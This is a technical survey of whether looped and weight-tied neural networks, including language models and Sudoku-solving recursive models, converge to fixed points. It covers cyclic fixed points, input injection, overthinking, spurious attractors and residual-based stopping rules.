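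Even if the states stop changing on the plateau, that wouldn't show that the plateau is an attractor, because a block that returns every state unchanged would produce the same result. Every state is a fixed point of such a block, and none attracts nearby states. Haggi-Mani and Rish describe the plateau blocks as approximate identity maps. The blocks also have separate weights, and the experiment never applied the same block twice.

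The measured states are an odd choice for studying what the network learned, because the training loss never depended on them. The loss counted only masked positions, where the input is always the same vector of zeros. The evaluation covered 4,096 unmasked positions, but each position passes through the network on its own, so its state depends only on which of the 16 symbols it holds, and there can be at most 16 different states. Their behaviour is a by-product of fitting the network to another input.

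The plateau also changed shape when Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) repeated the experiment a month later in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, training the same kind of network on sequences with long-range correlations. This time the drift declined smoothly, without the two jumps. Effective rank, a measure of how many directions the states spread over, fell from 12.7 to 1.8, whereas in the first paper it stayed between about 8 and 11.

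In the follow-up, Haggi-Mani and Rish also say that the plateau implies the usual eigenvalue condition for stability, but it does not. For a block that adds $m(z)$ to the state $z$, that condition is $|1 + \mu| < 1$ for every eigenvalue $\mu$ of the Jacobian of $m$ at the fixed point. An identity block adds nothing, so it has a perfect plateau, but every $\mu$ is 0 and $|1 + \mu|$ is exactly 1. Any push to the state therefore lasts forever.

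## Do networks that reuse one block settle without being built to?

A looped model applies the same map repeatedly, unlike an ordinary network, but repetition alone doesn't guarantee that the state settles. The usual training loss doesn't require it to settle either, because the loss depends only on the prediction after some number of loops, not on how the state would change with more loops.

DEQs grew out of the observation that networks that reuse one block tend to settle without being built to. An appendix to *Deep Equilibrium Models* follows the hidden states of two trained weight-tied networks, a transformer and a convolutional network called TrellisNet, on randomly chosen texts of 100 to 800 tokens. Both networks ran deeper than usual. Their states tended to converge, though the transformer's often oscillated around the fixed point. Bai and colleagues claimed this tendency only for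 certain update maps. Both networks limit the range of their outputs, TrellisNet with gates and the transformer with normalization, which keeps the state from growing without bound but does not prevent oscillation.

### Four language models, 128 loops

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four much larger looped models. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K mathematics problems, each followed by its worked solution. After every loop, the researchers measured how far the state was from the state at the 128th loop. None of the four models uses a solver, unlike the Attractor Models of Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad.

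| Model | Layers in the loop | Input injection | Loops in training | Over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B | 4 | yes | 32 on average | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1B | 6 | yes | 32 on average | settles |
| Parcae, 770M | 6 | yes | 8 on average | settles |
| Ouro, 1.4B | 24 | no | always 4 | drifts |

(The retrofitted Llama is an ordinary language model that researchers converted into a looped one by further training.)

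Because the distance must reach zero at loop 128 in every model, the important difference is how early it falls. In the first three models it fell quickly and stayed low, while Ouro's state kept moving throughout.

Ouro's individual steps did become small, but small steps don't guarantee that a state settles. For example, if the $n$th loop moves a state by $1/n$, always in the same direction, the state never settles. The 128th step is smaller than 0.01, yet loops 65 to 128 together move the state by 0.69.

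*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports shrinking steps on 1,000 texts for Huginn and for Parcae models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and concludes that these models contract to fixed points. This evidence is limited, because shrinking steps alone wouldn't have distinguished Huginn or the 770M Parcae from Ouro. For those two models, the 128-loop runs also support convergence.

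### A settled loop still moves

The layers inside a loop keep changing the state after the loop settles. Suppose a loop has two layers, where the first halves the state and the second adds 1. One pass through the loop turns $z$ into $z/2 + 1$, which has the fixed point 2. At that point, the first layer turns 2 into 1 and the second turns 1 back into 2. The loop settles even though the second layer has no fixed point on its own.

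Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point and prove that it is general. Write $B_1, \dots, B_k$ for the layers and suppose that one full loop leaves $X^*$ unchanged:

$$B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(X^*))\cdots) = X^*.$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides of the fixed-point equation for $X^*$, and writing $Y^* = B_1(X^*)$, shows that a loop starting at the second layer leaves $Y^*$ unchanged. By the same argument, each position in the loop has its own fixed point. In the retrofitted Llama, successive loops soon follow the same closed path.

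The attention patterns repeat as well. Blayney and colleagues prove that, for bounded inputs, a layer's attention pattern changes between loops by at most a constant times the change in that layer's input. Each layer therefore keeps its own role from loop to loop, and these roles resemble those in an ordinary network. The researchers measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. The resulting profile for the retrofitted Llama, taken over one loop and the layers before and after it, had a correlation of 0.89 with that of an ordinary Llama. Huginn was an exception, with a correlation of −0.24.

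This shows how a network can settle even though its last layers make large changes, as long as the first layers of the next loop undo them. Something similar happens in Ouro, though it never settles completely. Within its later loops, logit-lens accuracy falls and then rises, as the early layers move the state away from a finished prediction and the late layers bring it back.

### Why the loop has to re-read the input

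Without input injection, a loop that settles can lose information about its input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyzes this using the spectral radius of the Jacobian at a fixed point. If the radius is well below 1, the input's effect soon fades, and if it is above 1, the fixed point is unstable. Just below 1, the effect fades slowly, but the fixed point's position can become extremely sensitive to the weights. A loop without injection could still keep some inputs distinct by having many attractors, but it would lose the difference between inputs in the same basin. Ouro may therefore work better if it doesn't settle.

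To separate the effects of design from those of training, Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer networks with random weights. They switched input injection on and off and varied where the network normalizes (rescales each token's vector to a standard size). Most versions with injection were stable, and none without it were. Ouro's arrangement of normalization was unstable even with injection, and the researchers could not explain why. Some networks also began to oscillate when the loop had 16 layers.

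One version without injection did not settle, though measuring only the direction of its state would have suggested that it did. This version normalized the input to each sublayer but not the state itself. The state's direction soon stopped changing, but its length kept growing, so each loop's contribution became smaller relative to the state.

Part of the explanation comes from writing one loop as

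$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e),$$

where $x_t$ is the state after $t$ loops, $e$ is the embedded input, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and $R$ is everything nonlinear that the layers add. If we drop $R$, the state converges from every start only if the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix combines the state and the input, and $A$ is the half of it that multiplies the state. If the state has $D$ numbers and the entries of $A$ start as independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spectral radius is close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ for large $D$. A common way of choosing initial weights makes this about 0.82.

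Training didn't push it above 1. Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. They also list 0.24 for Huginn but point out that the analysis holds only for Parcae and the retrofitted models. Huginn and Ouro normalize the state itself, so the equation above doesn't describe them.

Even where the equation holds, dropping $R$ leaves out the layers' contribution. The map $\tanh(0.5z + 1)$ equals $z$ plus the contribution $\tanh(0.5z + 1) - z$, so it has $A = 1$, yet it converges. A spectral radius below 1 does keep the state bounded in the retrofitted models. Their sublayers normalize their inputs, so $R$ can't grow with the state, while $A$ keeps shrinking whatever has accumulated. If $A$ halves a one-number state and the other two terms together add at most 2 per loop, a state that starts below 4 in size stays below 4, though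 it could still oscillate within that range.

A training experiment gives better evidence about cause. Blayney and colleagues replaced $A$ with a single number $\rho$ in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model and trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing in longer runs, and perplexity rose once the number of loops exceeded the training range. The stable versions kept a steady perplexity. Since all the versions re-read the input, re-reading alone isn't enough to make the loop settle, and the loop also has to shrink the old state it carries forward.

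### Training at random depths

Ouro was also trained differently from the other three models. It always ran four loops, whereas they ran a random number. A model trained at random depths has to predict well after few loops or many, which is easy if its state stops changing once it gives good predictions. Training therefore favoured settling in these three models, although they were not built to settle in the way a DEQ is.

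*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on small models that both re-read the input. The model always trained with four loops had a loss of 1.97 at four loops and 2.50 at 16. The model trained with a random number of loops, four on average, had a loss of about 1.88 at both depths.

A model trained with a fixed number of loops can still work well when run for more. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models of Huginn's design with exactly five loops. Running the trained models for 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25% when training had backpropagated through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated through only the last two. A likely reason is that full backpropagation can fit each loop to its place in the sequence, whereas backpropagating through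 only the last two trains the block to improve whatever state it receives.

Model size seems to matter too. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight looped models and counted a token as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as large as its early ones. The three models that re-read the input settled for 98–100% of tokens. Two Ouro models don't re-read the input, and both were trained with a fixed four loops, but the 1.4-billion-parameter version settled for 10–19% of tokens and the 2.6-billion-parameter version for 93–96%.

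The larger Ouro model began as a copy of the smaller one with its layers repeated, so each of its loops is roughly two loops of the smaller model, and its steps have more time to shrink. The test is also lenient, because a state whose $n$th step has size $1/n$ would pass after enough loops without ever settling. Both Ouro models ran for only six loops.

### Token by token

Averages over a whole text hide large differences between tokens. Logan measured these differences in a model with 57 million parameters, trained with an average of eight loops. After each loop, Logan compared the model's predicted probabilities for the next token with those from the previous loop, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The last column shows how many tokens still had a divergence above 0.001.

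| Loop | Change in output | Change in state | Tokens still moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 24.7 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 7.85 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 2.60 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 1.52 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| 12 | 0.000033 | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.030 | 0.1% |

Each step in the state is about 0.6 times as long as the one before it in the early loops, and about 0.7 times in the last few. Steps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite distance, unlike steps of size $1/n$. If the factor stayed at 0.7, all the steps after loop 16 would add up to about 0.07. This is good evidence of convergence, though it comes from one small model and one training run. (Logan writes that the median token converges by loop six, but 72.7% of tokens were still moving then, so the median lies between loops six and seven.)

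The number of loops a token needs depends partly on what kind of token it is. Logan tried a rule that stops each token once its output stops changing. It stopped spaces after 3.6 loops on average and words after 4.25. Training also seems to affect how many loops are needed. The loss stopped improving at about eight loops in this model and about four in the smaller one, matching the average number of loops used to train each.

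Huang and colleagues found similar variation in Huginn. They counted a token as converged once its state changed by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Tokens converged at different depths, which were only weakly related to position in the text (rank correlation 0.14). Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, even though their states depend on the earlier ones. This can happen because a token that counts as converged can still change slightly.

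They then applied a far stricter test to two small models of the same design, one trained with exactly five loops and the other with a random number averaging five. A text passed only if each of its roughly 1,500 tokens changed by no more than one part in 100,000 for eight loops in a row and further checks then ruled out cycles. The fixed-depth model passed on 206 of 304 texts and the random-depth model on 191. The texts that passed typically needed more than a hundred loops, and about a third of all texts had not passed by the limit of 1,024.

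The fixed-depth model often has a fixed point too, but it normally operates far from that point. Huang and colleagues stopped the earlier tokens after five loops and let only the last token settle. Compared with letting every token settle, this shifted the last token's final state by 27% in the fixed-depth model and by 3.3% in the random-depth model. In this comparison, random depths brought the model's states after five loops much closer to the fixed point but didn't make convergence more common.

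### States that circle

The states of some tokens never settle, and earlier researchers had seen some in Huginn that orbit and others that slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues searched for both behaviours across the GSM8K test set and found them in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens, or 0.14% after a long system prompt describing the assistant's character. They found almost none in the retrofitted Llama.

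These percentages depend on a generous definition of settling. A token counted as settled if its state stayed within about 18 degrees of its final direction for at least 90% of the loops, so a state still moving in a small orbit would count. The researchers warn that the numbers change considerably with the thresholds. In a test of whole texts, one unsettled token among 1,500 is enough to fail, so rare exceptions matter more.

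Even when a state settles, oscillation can slow it down. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. They split the state's error near a solution into a slow oscillating part and the rest. The slowest-shrinking part limits how fast the total error shrinks, as it does for a DEQ's solver. If the oscillating part shrinks by 5% per loop and drives the rest, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 135 loops, even if the rest would need only ten on its own.

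The slow part flipped direction at every loop in one network and spiralled in another. When Park and Rusch removed the flipping part once, close to the solution, the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. But suppressing it earlier, before the answer had stabilized, made the network worse at its task, so the oscillation was apparently part of the computation.

The architecture doesn't determine which behaviour appears. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026), networks with the same design but different random initial weights lose their stable fixed point in different ways as a control input increases. In some, an eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches 1 and the fixed point disappears. In others, a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches absolute value 1, and the state can start to circle.

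### Other starting points

All these measurements cover only the paths that the states happened to take. A small change from one loop to the next means that the fixed-point residual is small at that state, but not that the map has only one fixed point or that every starting state leads to it.

A single run can reveal little about a map. The map $\tanh(2z)$ has two attractors, but a run that starts at 0.01 and ends at 0.957 gives no sign that a start at −0.01 would lead to −0.957. A short run can even be misleading about where its own state will end up. From 0.000001, each of the first ten steps is smaller than about 0.0005 because the start is so close to the unstable fixed point at 0. The state then moves away and ends at 0.957.

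Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this. They computed the last token's final state twice, once by updating all the tokens together and once by settling the earlier tokens first. On texts that passed the strict test, the two results differed by at most slightly more than one part in a million, and starting the last token from zero didn't change this. They also prove that the two methods must agree if the last token's update is a contraction. But agreement doesn't prove that the update is a contraction, because two runs that start in the same basin would also agree.

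Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state. The models that re-read the input still answered about as well as before, even when the noise was very large, while the others broke down. The wording of the answers did change. Since the models always chose the most likely next token, the state after looping must still have depended somewhat on the starting state.

### Extra loops that spoil an answer

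If a network's state hasn't settled, more loops can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. Repeating blocks of ordinary language models also made them worse, but the models discussed here were trained to use loops, either from the start or later.

Olszowiec and colleagues had Ouro-1.4B predict each next token in texts where the right answer was known. Its accuracy peaked at the third or fourth loop, and running it two loops beyond its training depth lowered accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580. A version trained further for reasoning did best at the first or second loop on most datasets. Over six loops, this version changed a correct first guess to a wrong one on 9.1% of tokens and corrected a wrong first guess on only 7.0%. Across the eight models, the last loop was wrong but an earlier loop was right for 3–11% of tokens.

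The effect can be much larger. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes models trained only on their final output, in a task where a simulator supplies the correct answer at every position. The models learned to compute the answer but not to keep it, and their accuracy fell from 100% at the loop where training stopped to 22.3% at loop 64.

Changing a looped model's design can reduce the harm from running extra loops. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports that an ordinary looped model with 191 million parameters had a loss 0.454 higher when run for eight loops, more than it was trained with. With a modified design, the loss rose by only 0.060. In a 3-billion-parameter version of that design, one extra loop raised the average score on 13 tasks from 49.45% to 50.17%.

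Extra loops can also repair answers. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, built models that fill in masked words over several rounds and loop a few layers within each round. Their language models kept improving at 24 loops, twice the maximum in training. On one Sudoku puzzle, a small model of this kind made 24 errors with one loop, 7 with two and none with three. Accuracy did not rise on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where it was 25.7% with six loops and 25.3% with 12, a difference within the variation between runs.

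Huginn, which does settle, behaved differently from Ouro in the same next-token test. Its accuracy rose from 0.454 to 0.620 over 16 loops, with nearly all of the gain in the first ten, and never fell. The model computes its prediction from the state, so once the state stops changing, more loops can't change the prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

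## Do learned fixed points coincide with correct answers?

A low fixed-point residual shows that a state has almost stopped changing, but not that it gives the right answer. The one-dimensional map $\tanh(2z + x)$ provides an example. Suppose the task is to report the sign of $x$, and the answer is the sign of the final state. With $x = 0.3$, the map has one attractor at 0.978, which gives the right answer, and another at −0.908, which gives the wrong one and is therefore called a spurious attractor. An unstable fixed point at −0.311 separates their basins. The residual goes to zero at both attractors, and if the starting states come from a standard normal distribution, about 38% of runs end at the spurious one.

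If the task were instead to report the opposite of the sign of $x$, every basin and residual would stay the same, but 0.978 would become the spurious attractor. The dynamics alone don't determine which attractor is correct, so any link between convergence and correctness has to come from training.

### Training attractors to be correct

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tried to train looped models whose stable states are correct solutions to two kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme contains very hard 9-by-9 Sudokus, with 1,000 original puzzles for training and 422,786 for testing. Maze-Unique contains 30-by-30 mazes with exactly one shortest path. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

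The starting point was a feedforward network with 42 separate blocks, which solved 93.8% of its training Sudokus but only 2.6% of new ones. Two blocks applied 21 times each, with a twentieth of the parameters, solved 32.6% of new ones. Running the loop 16 times longer, and updating the weights during the run, raised accuracy to 74.7%. Training split the longer run into segments. After each one, the program compared the decoded answer with the solution, updated the weights, and continued from the same state without passing gradients back to earlier segments. Collecting the same losses but updating the weights only at the end gave 47.1%.

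Two further additions, a second state that updates at a different rate and a learned rule for halting, brought the score to 84.8%. The resulting model is essentially the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small puzzle solver from 2025, and Huang and colleagues use it as their baseline.

Their own contribution is to add randomness during training. Each run starts from a random state instead of a fixed one, and each update includes a little noise:

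$$z_{k+1} = z_k + (1 - \lambda)\big(f(z_k; x) - z_k\big) + \beta\,\epsilon_k.$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is a vector of standard normal random numbers, $\lambda = 0.05$ slightly shortens each step, and $\beta = 0.01$ sets the strength of the noise. With random starts, training covers more of the state space, so a run that starts somewhere unusual and ends at a wrong answer adds to the loss. The noise is meant to move runs out of weak spurious attractors.

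After training, computation scales with depth, the number of iterations in one run, and breadth, the number of runs from different random starts. On Sudoku, one iteration applies 42 layers.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, 64 layers | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| TRM, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 16 iterations | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
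| Equilibrium Reasoner, 64 iterations, 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

With equal computation, the new training added 1.6 points on Sudoku and 37.3 on mazes. The Sudoku gain is small but seems real, since it averaged about the same over five training runs. Most of the increase from 84.8% to 99.8% comes from using 512 times as many iterations per puzzle. The maze models were deliberately small because larger ones scored close to perfect, so the low figures in that column are weak evidence of what the older designs could do at full size.

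Training never used more than 16 iterations, but accuracy kept rising far beyond that. On a sample of 2,048 Sudokus, a single run scored 84.3% after 16 iterations, 90.9% after 64, 94.6% after 256 and 96.1% after 1,024, which amounts to 43,008 layers. The 99.8% accuracy on the full set came from using 128 starts, not from these very long runs. With 64 iterations and 128 starts, the 2,048-puzzle sample scored only 97.9%, about ten times the error rate on the full set. Chance can't explain that gap in a random sample of this size, so the two evaluations must differ in some other, unexplained way.

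It is also unclear which part of the randomness matters. Randomizing either state alone gave 86.3%, and randomizing both gave 86.0%. *Resample the Answer* (2026) notes that these were single runs and that evidence from other recursive models is mixed.

### Four landscapes

Huang and colleagues distinguish four situations to explain when extra computation helps. They illustrate each with Sudoku puzzles, running the model from 512 random starts and recording where the runs end.

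| Attractors for a given puzzle | Why a run fails | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| None is correct | Every state it can settle in is wrong | Better training; more computation is useless |
| Correct and spurious ones coexist | It enters the wrong basin | More starts |
| The correct one is hard to reach | The correct basin is narrow or pulls weakly | More starts to find it, more iterations to settle in it |
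| The correct one has a broad basin | It stops too early | More iterations |

The $\tanh$ example with $x = 0.3$ is the second situation. More iterations only bring a run closer to the attractor it is already approaching, whereas a new start has a 62% chance of landing in the correct basin. Even if that chance were only 5%, at least one of 128 starts would land there with a probability of 99.9%.

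Even when some runs reach the correct attractor, the method still has to select one of them. A majority vote fails if most runs agree on the same wrong answer. Huang and colleagues instead choose the run with the smallest average residual over its last three iterations, which favours the attractor with the fastest convergence. In the $\tanh$ example, the slope is 0.09 at the correct attractor and 0.35 at the spurious one, so after the same number of steps the correct run has the smaller residual and is chosen. If the other attractor were the correct one, the same rule would choose the wrong answer whenever runs reached both attractors.

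On the baseline TRM, this rule can do worse than a majority vote because some runs converge to spurious attractors. After training with random starts and noise, it matches or beats the vote for the same number of starts. This is the paper's best evidence that training can link convergence to correctness, because the rule compares runs on the same puzzle with the same amount of computation. The headline plot, which shows error and residual falling together as the budget grows, is weaker evidence because extra iterations could lower both even if the residual did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

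### The dispute over fixed points

The TRM was a response to a claim about fixed points in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow state stays fixed. Then the slow module updates once, which gives the fast one a new target to settle toward. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence. They argue that it is needed because an ordinary recurrent network settles too soon, after which further steps do nothing. With 27 million parameters, the HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

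Wang and colleagues trained their model with a one-step gradient, which they justify by assuming that its modules have reached fixed points. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, doubts that they have. In every experiment, the model ran only four module updates before the two that carry the gradient. The plot that Wang and colleagues offer as evidence of convergence uses a much longer schedule, and even there the slow module's residual stays well above zero at every step. The fast module's residual falls but remains substantial.

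Jolicoeur-Martineau therefore dropped the assumption. The TRM uses a single two-layer network and two states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate reasoning. Training backpropagates through a full round of updates, which is the change that accounts for the jump from 56.5% to 87.4% mentioned earlier. (Huang and colleagues got 84.8% when they trained the model themselves.)

The objection is convincing about training, where a handful of updates can't be expected to reach a fixed point, but a trained model might still approach one over a longer run. Huang and colleagues argue that these models do converge in a weaker sense, to an attractor that may be a fixed point, a stable region or a repeating cycle. This broader definition is hard to reconcile with their use of the residual. A state that alternates forever under $\tanh(-2z)$ has reached its attractor, but its residual stays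 at 1.91.

### Leaving right answers and staying at wrong ones

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that on the hard puzzles a trained HRM was built for, its decoded grid stays right once it is right, as Wang and colleagues assumed. They also tested it on very easy puzzles, made by hiding a single row or a single cell of a completed Sudoku. On these, the HRM kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and with one cell missing it sometimes never found the answer.

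They attribute these failures to training only on very hard puzzles, which gave the model little practice with nearly finished ones. When they added copies of the training puzzles with some of the answers filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. Training therefore has to cover states near the correct answer to make it a fixed point. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise requires that imperfect states near a useful solution move toward it.

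Some runs fail in the opposite way: they settle at a state that decodes to a wrong grid and stay there. Others stay near such a state for many steps and then jump to the solution. In one case that Ren and Liu mapped in detail, the HRM had two attractors, one right and one wrong, with a clear boundary between them. They scored decoded grids by counting repeated digits in each row, column and box. The wrong attractor appeared to be a shallow local minimum of this count, so a path from there to the solution first has to pass through grids with slightly more repeats. They checked this on a two-dimensional slice of a very large state space, so it may not be a minimum in every direction.

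To escape the traps, Ren and Liu gave the model several equivalent forms of the same puzzle, such as with the digits renamed, and also used ten versions of the network saved during training. They took a majority vote among the runs that the model's learned halting rule had ended. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%. The gain is consistent with coexisting attractors but isn't strong evidence for them, because voting over varied attempts improves many kinds of model.

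*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives better evidence that spurious attractors exist, with 51 computer-assisted proofs for small networks trained on 4-by-4 Sudokus. As the embedded input changes gradually, an attracting fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid meets an unstable one, and both vanish. The same happens in the $\tanh$ map, where raising $x$ from 0.3 moves the spurious attractor and the unstable fixed point together until they merge at −0.707, when $x$ is about 0.533. Beyond that value, every starting point leads to the right answer.

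### Unfinished runs

A wrong answer can also mean that the computation hasn't finished. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran two versions of the TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved at some point rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the one without. Both versions went on to solve more than two thirds of the puzzles they hadn't solved by step 16. Neither was trained with random starts or noise, so much of the benefit of depth that Huang and colleagues report seems to come from the basic design.

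In the attention version, the amount of change in the reasoning state separated solved puzzles from unsolved ones very well. At step 16, the median change per step was 2.5% on puzzles the model had already solved and 76% on those it would solve later. On puzzles it never solved, the state typically kept changing to the end. Of the 875 puzzles the model solved, it kept the solution once found on 859, and lost but later recovered it on the other 16.

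When this TRM fails, it therefore typically wanders, whereas Ren and Liu draw attention to HRM runs that get stuck. The two findings are compatible because Ren and Liu also saw failed runs that wandered and don't say how common each kind was, and because a median can hide a minority of TRM runs that end at wrong fixed points.

Both models reach the answer abruptly. In the HRM, the error on a single puzzle stays flat for many steps and then drops to zero almost at once. In the TRM, for puzzles solved after step 16, the median change in the answer state jumps from 24% to 88% at the step that solves the puzzle, then collapses. A falling residual is therefore a poor measure of progress, although a residual that has already collapsed is a good sign that the puzzle is solved.

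### Stopping when the state stops

If convergence means that the model has finished, it can also serve as the stopping rule. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, loop a single block, without the two levels of the HRM and TRM, until

$$\frac{\|z - f(z; x)\|_\infty}{\|f(z; x)\|_\infty}$$

falls below a tolerance such as 0.1, where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in a vector. Some inputs make the state circle a fixed point without reaching it. The solver then takes smaller steps, moving only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to $f(z; x)$, and it lowers $\eta$ again whenever the residual has stopped improving for several steps. Movahedi and colleagues prove that a small enough $\eta$ makes the iteration converge near a fixed point if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a real part below 1. The same damping repaired the $\tanh$ example with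 $w = -2$.

The stopping rule measures the full distance from $z$ to $f(z; x)$. If it measured how far the state actually moved, shorter steps could make the model appear to have converged when it hadn't. But the loop also ends when $\eta$ becomes very small, in which case the model stops without having converged.

Movahedi and colleagues' 7-million-parameter model solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles from a single start. When they tried to reproduce the Attractor Model's reported 91.4% on these puzzles, they got 71.4%. They also compared their rule with learned halting on a task that requires tracking the combined effect of a sequence of permutations. After training on sequences of length 32, their model scored 98.1% at length 128. A TRM with an added layer suited to the task scored 91.4% when it used its full budget of steps and 65.3% with learned halting.

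In the TRM and in Equilibrium Reasoners, the learned rule is an extra output trained to predict whether the current answer is correct. It can fail on sequences longer than those it has seen, as it did here, but in Huang and colleagues' Sudoku experiments it cut the average number of iterations from 1,024 to 58.7 while accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. The residual needs no extra training, and its meaning doesn't change with the length of the input, but a model that stops at a spurious attractor passes the residual test just as easily as one that stops at the solution.

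A model also doesn't need to settle at a fixed point to answer correctly. If its state alternates between 0.957 and −0.957, an answer read from the state's absolute value never changes. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) averages a model's predictions over the states that a long run keeps visiting. On mazes and Sudokus, its models gave stable, correct predictions even while the state kept moving. A rule that stops only when the residual falls would run such a model to its iteration limit every time.

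### Finished algorithms as fixed points

For many classical algorithms, the correct answer is a fixed point by design. A shortest-path algorithm, for example, keeps a tentative distance from town A to every town and repeatedly replaces it with the length of the best route through a neighbour. Suppose the road from A to B has length 1, B to C has length 1, and A to C has length 5. Starting from $(0, \infty, \infty)$, the distances become $(0, 1, 5)$ and then $(0, 1, 2)$, and further updates change nothing.

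*The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (Georgiev, Liò and Buffelli, 2024) uses this property to train a DEQ to imitate algorithms. Its update map is a network that passes messages along the edges of a graph. Earlier networks imitated an algorithm one step at a time and often had to be given the right number of steps. The DEQ needs only the final answer for training.

Even an exact algorithm can have wrong fixed points, though. Suppose the road from A to B has length 1 again, and a road of length 0 connects B and C in both directions. The distances from A to B and C should both be 1. But if both estimates are 0.5, the update leaves them there, because each town seems to have a route of length 0.5 through the other. The algorithm gets the right answer because it starts with both estimates at infinity.

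In *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*, Georgiev, Wilson and colleagues address this kind of ambiguity in their theory. In the mathematics of programming languages, the meaning of a loop is the least fixed point of an equation, roughly the solution that adds nothing beyond what the loop itself computes. They therefore changed their solver to return the first state that passes the convergence test instead of the one with the smallest residual. The theory motivates this change but doesn't guarantee that it works, because the theory's fixed point is a function that maps every starting state to its final state, whereas the network solves for a single state.

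The training inputs had 8 to 16 elements, and the test inputs had 64. The baseline is a step-by-step network that receives the true number of steps.

| Algorithm | Step-by-step network | Equilibrium network |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Shortest paths (Bellman–Ford) | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Sorting | 27.1% | 86.9% |
| Depth-first search | 16.9% | 40.6% |
| Binary search | 94.7% | 59.0% |
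| Average of ten algorithms | 71.4% | 75.4% |

The equilibrium network's higher average depends on sorting. Over the other nine algorithms, it averages about 74% and the baseline 76%. The baseline's sorting score is also unstable, since a similar network scored 63.2% in the earlier paper.

Binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, is the clearest failure. Georgiev and colleagues found that the network had overfitted to the usual way of presenting the task. Accuracy rose to 77.3% when they also trained the solver's states to follow those of the step-by-step network, and a redesigned version of the task with a more powerful network reached 87.0%. None of the networks they tested did well on depth-first search, which explores one branch of a graph to its end before trying the next. The accuracy figures don't show whether the failed runs settled at wrong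 states or never settled. An earlier blog post, *Deep Equilibrium Models For Algorithmic Reasoning*, also reports only partial success and difficulty making the approach work across all the algorithms tested.

When Georgiev and colleagues stopped the solver at a relative error of 10% instead of a strict tolerance, accuracy barely changed and the network ran much faster. The decoded answer evidently stabilizes well before the state does.

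### How much a low residual proves

Huang and colleagues work out conditions under which a low residual does imply a correct answer. Suppose that the update map contracts by a factor $L < 1$ throughout a basin with fixed point $z^*$, so that the residual limits the distance to $z^*$ as it does for any contraction. Suppose also that $z^*$ decodes to the correct answer, and that in every cell the score of the right digit exceeds the score of its closest rival by at least $\gamma$. If moving the state by one unit can change any such lead by at most $G$, the decoded answer is correct whenever

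$$\|f(z; x) - z\| < \frac{(1 - L)\,\gamma}{G}.$$

With $L = 0.9$, $\gamma = 2$ and $G = 4$, a residual below 0.05 is enough. The result protects against stopping too early but not against a spurious attractor, because it assumes that $z^*$ is correct.

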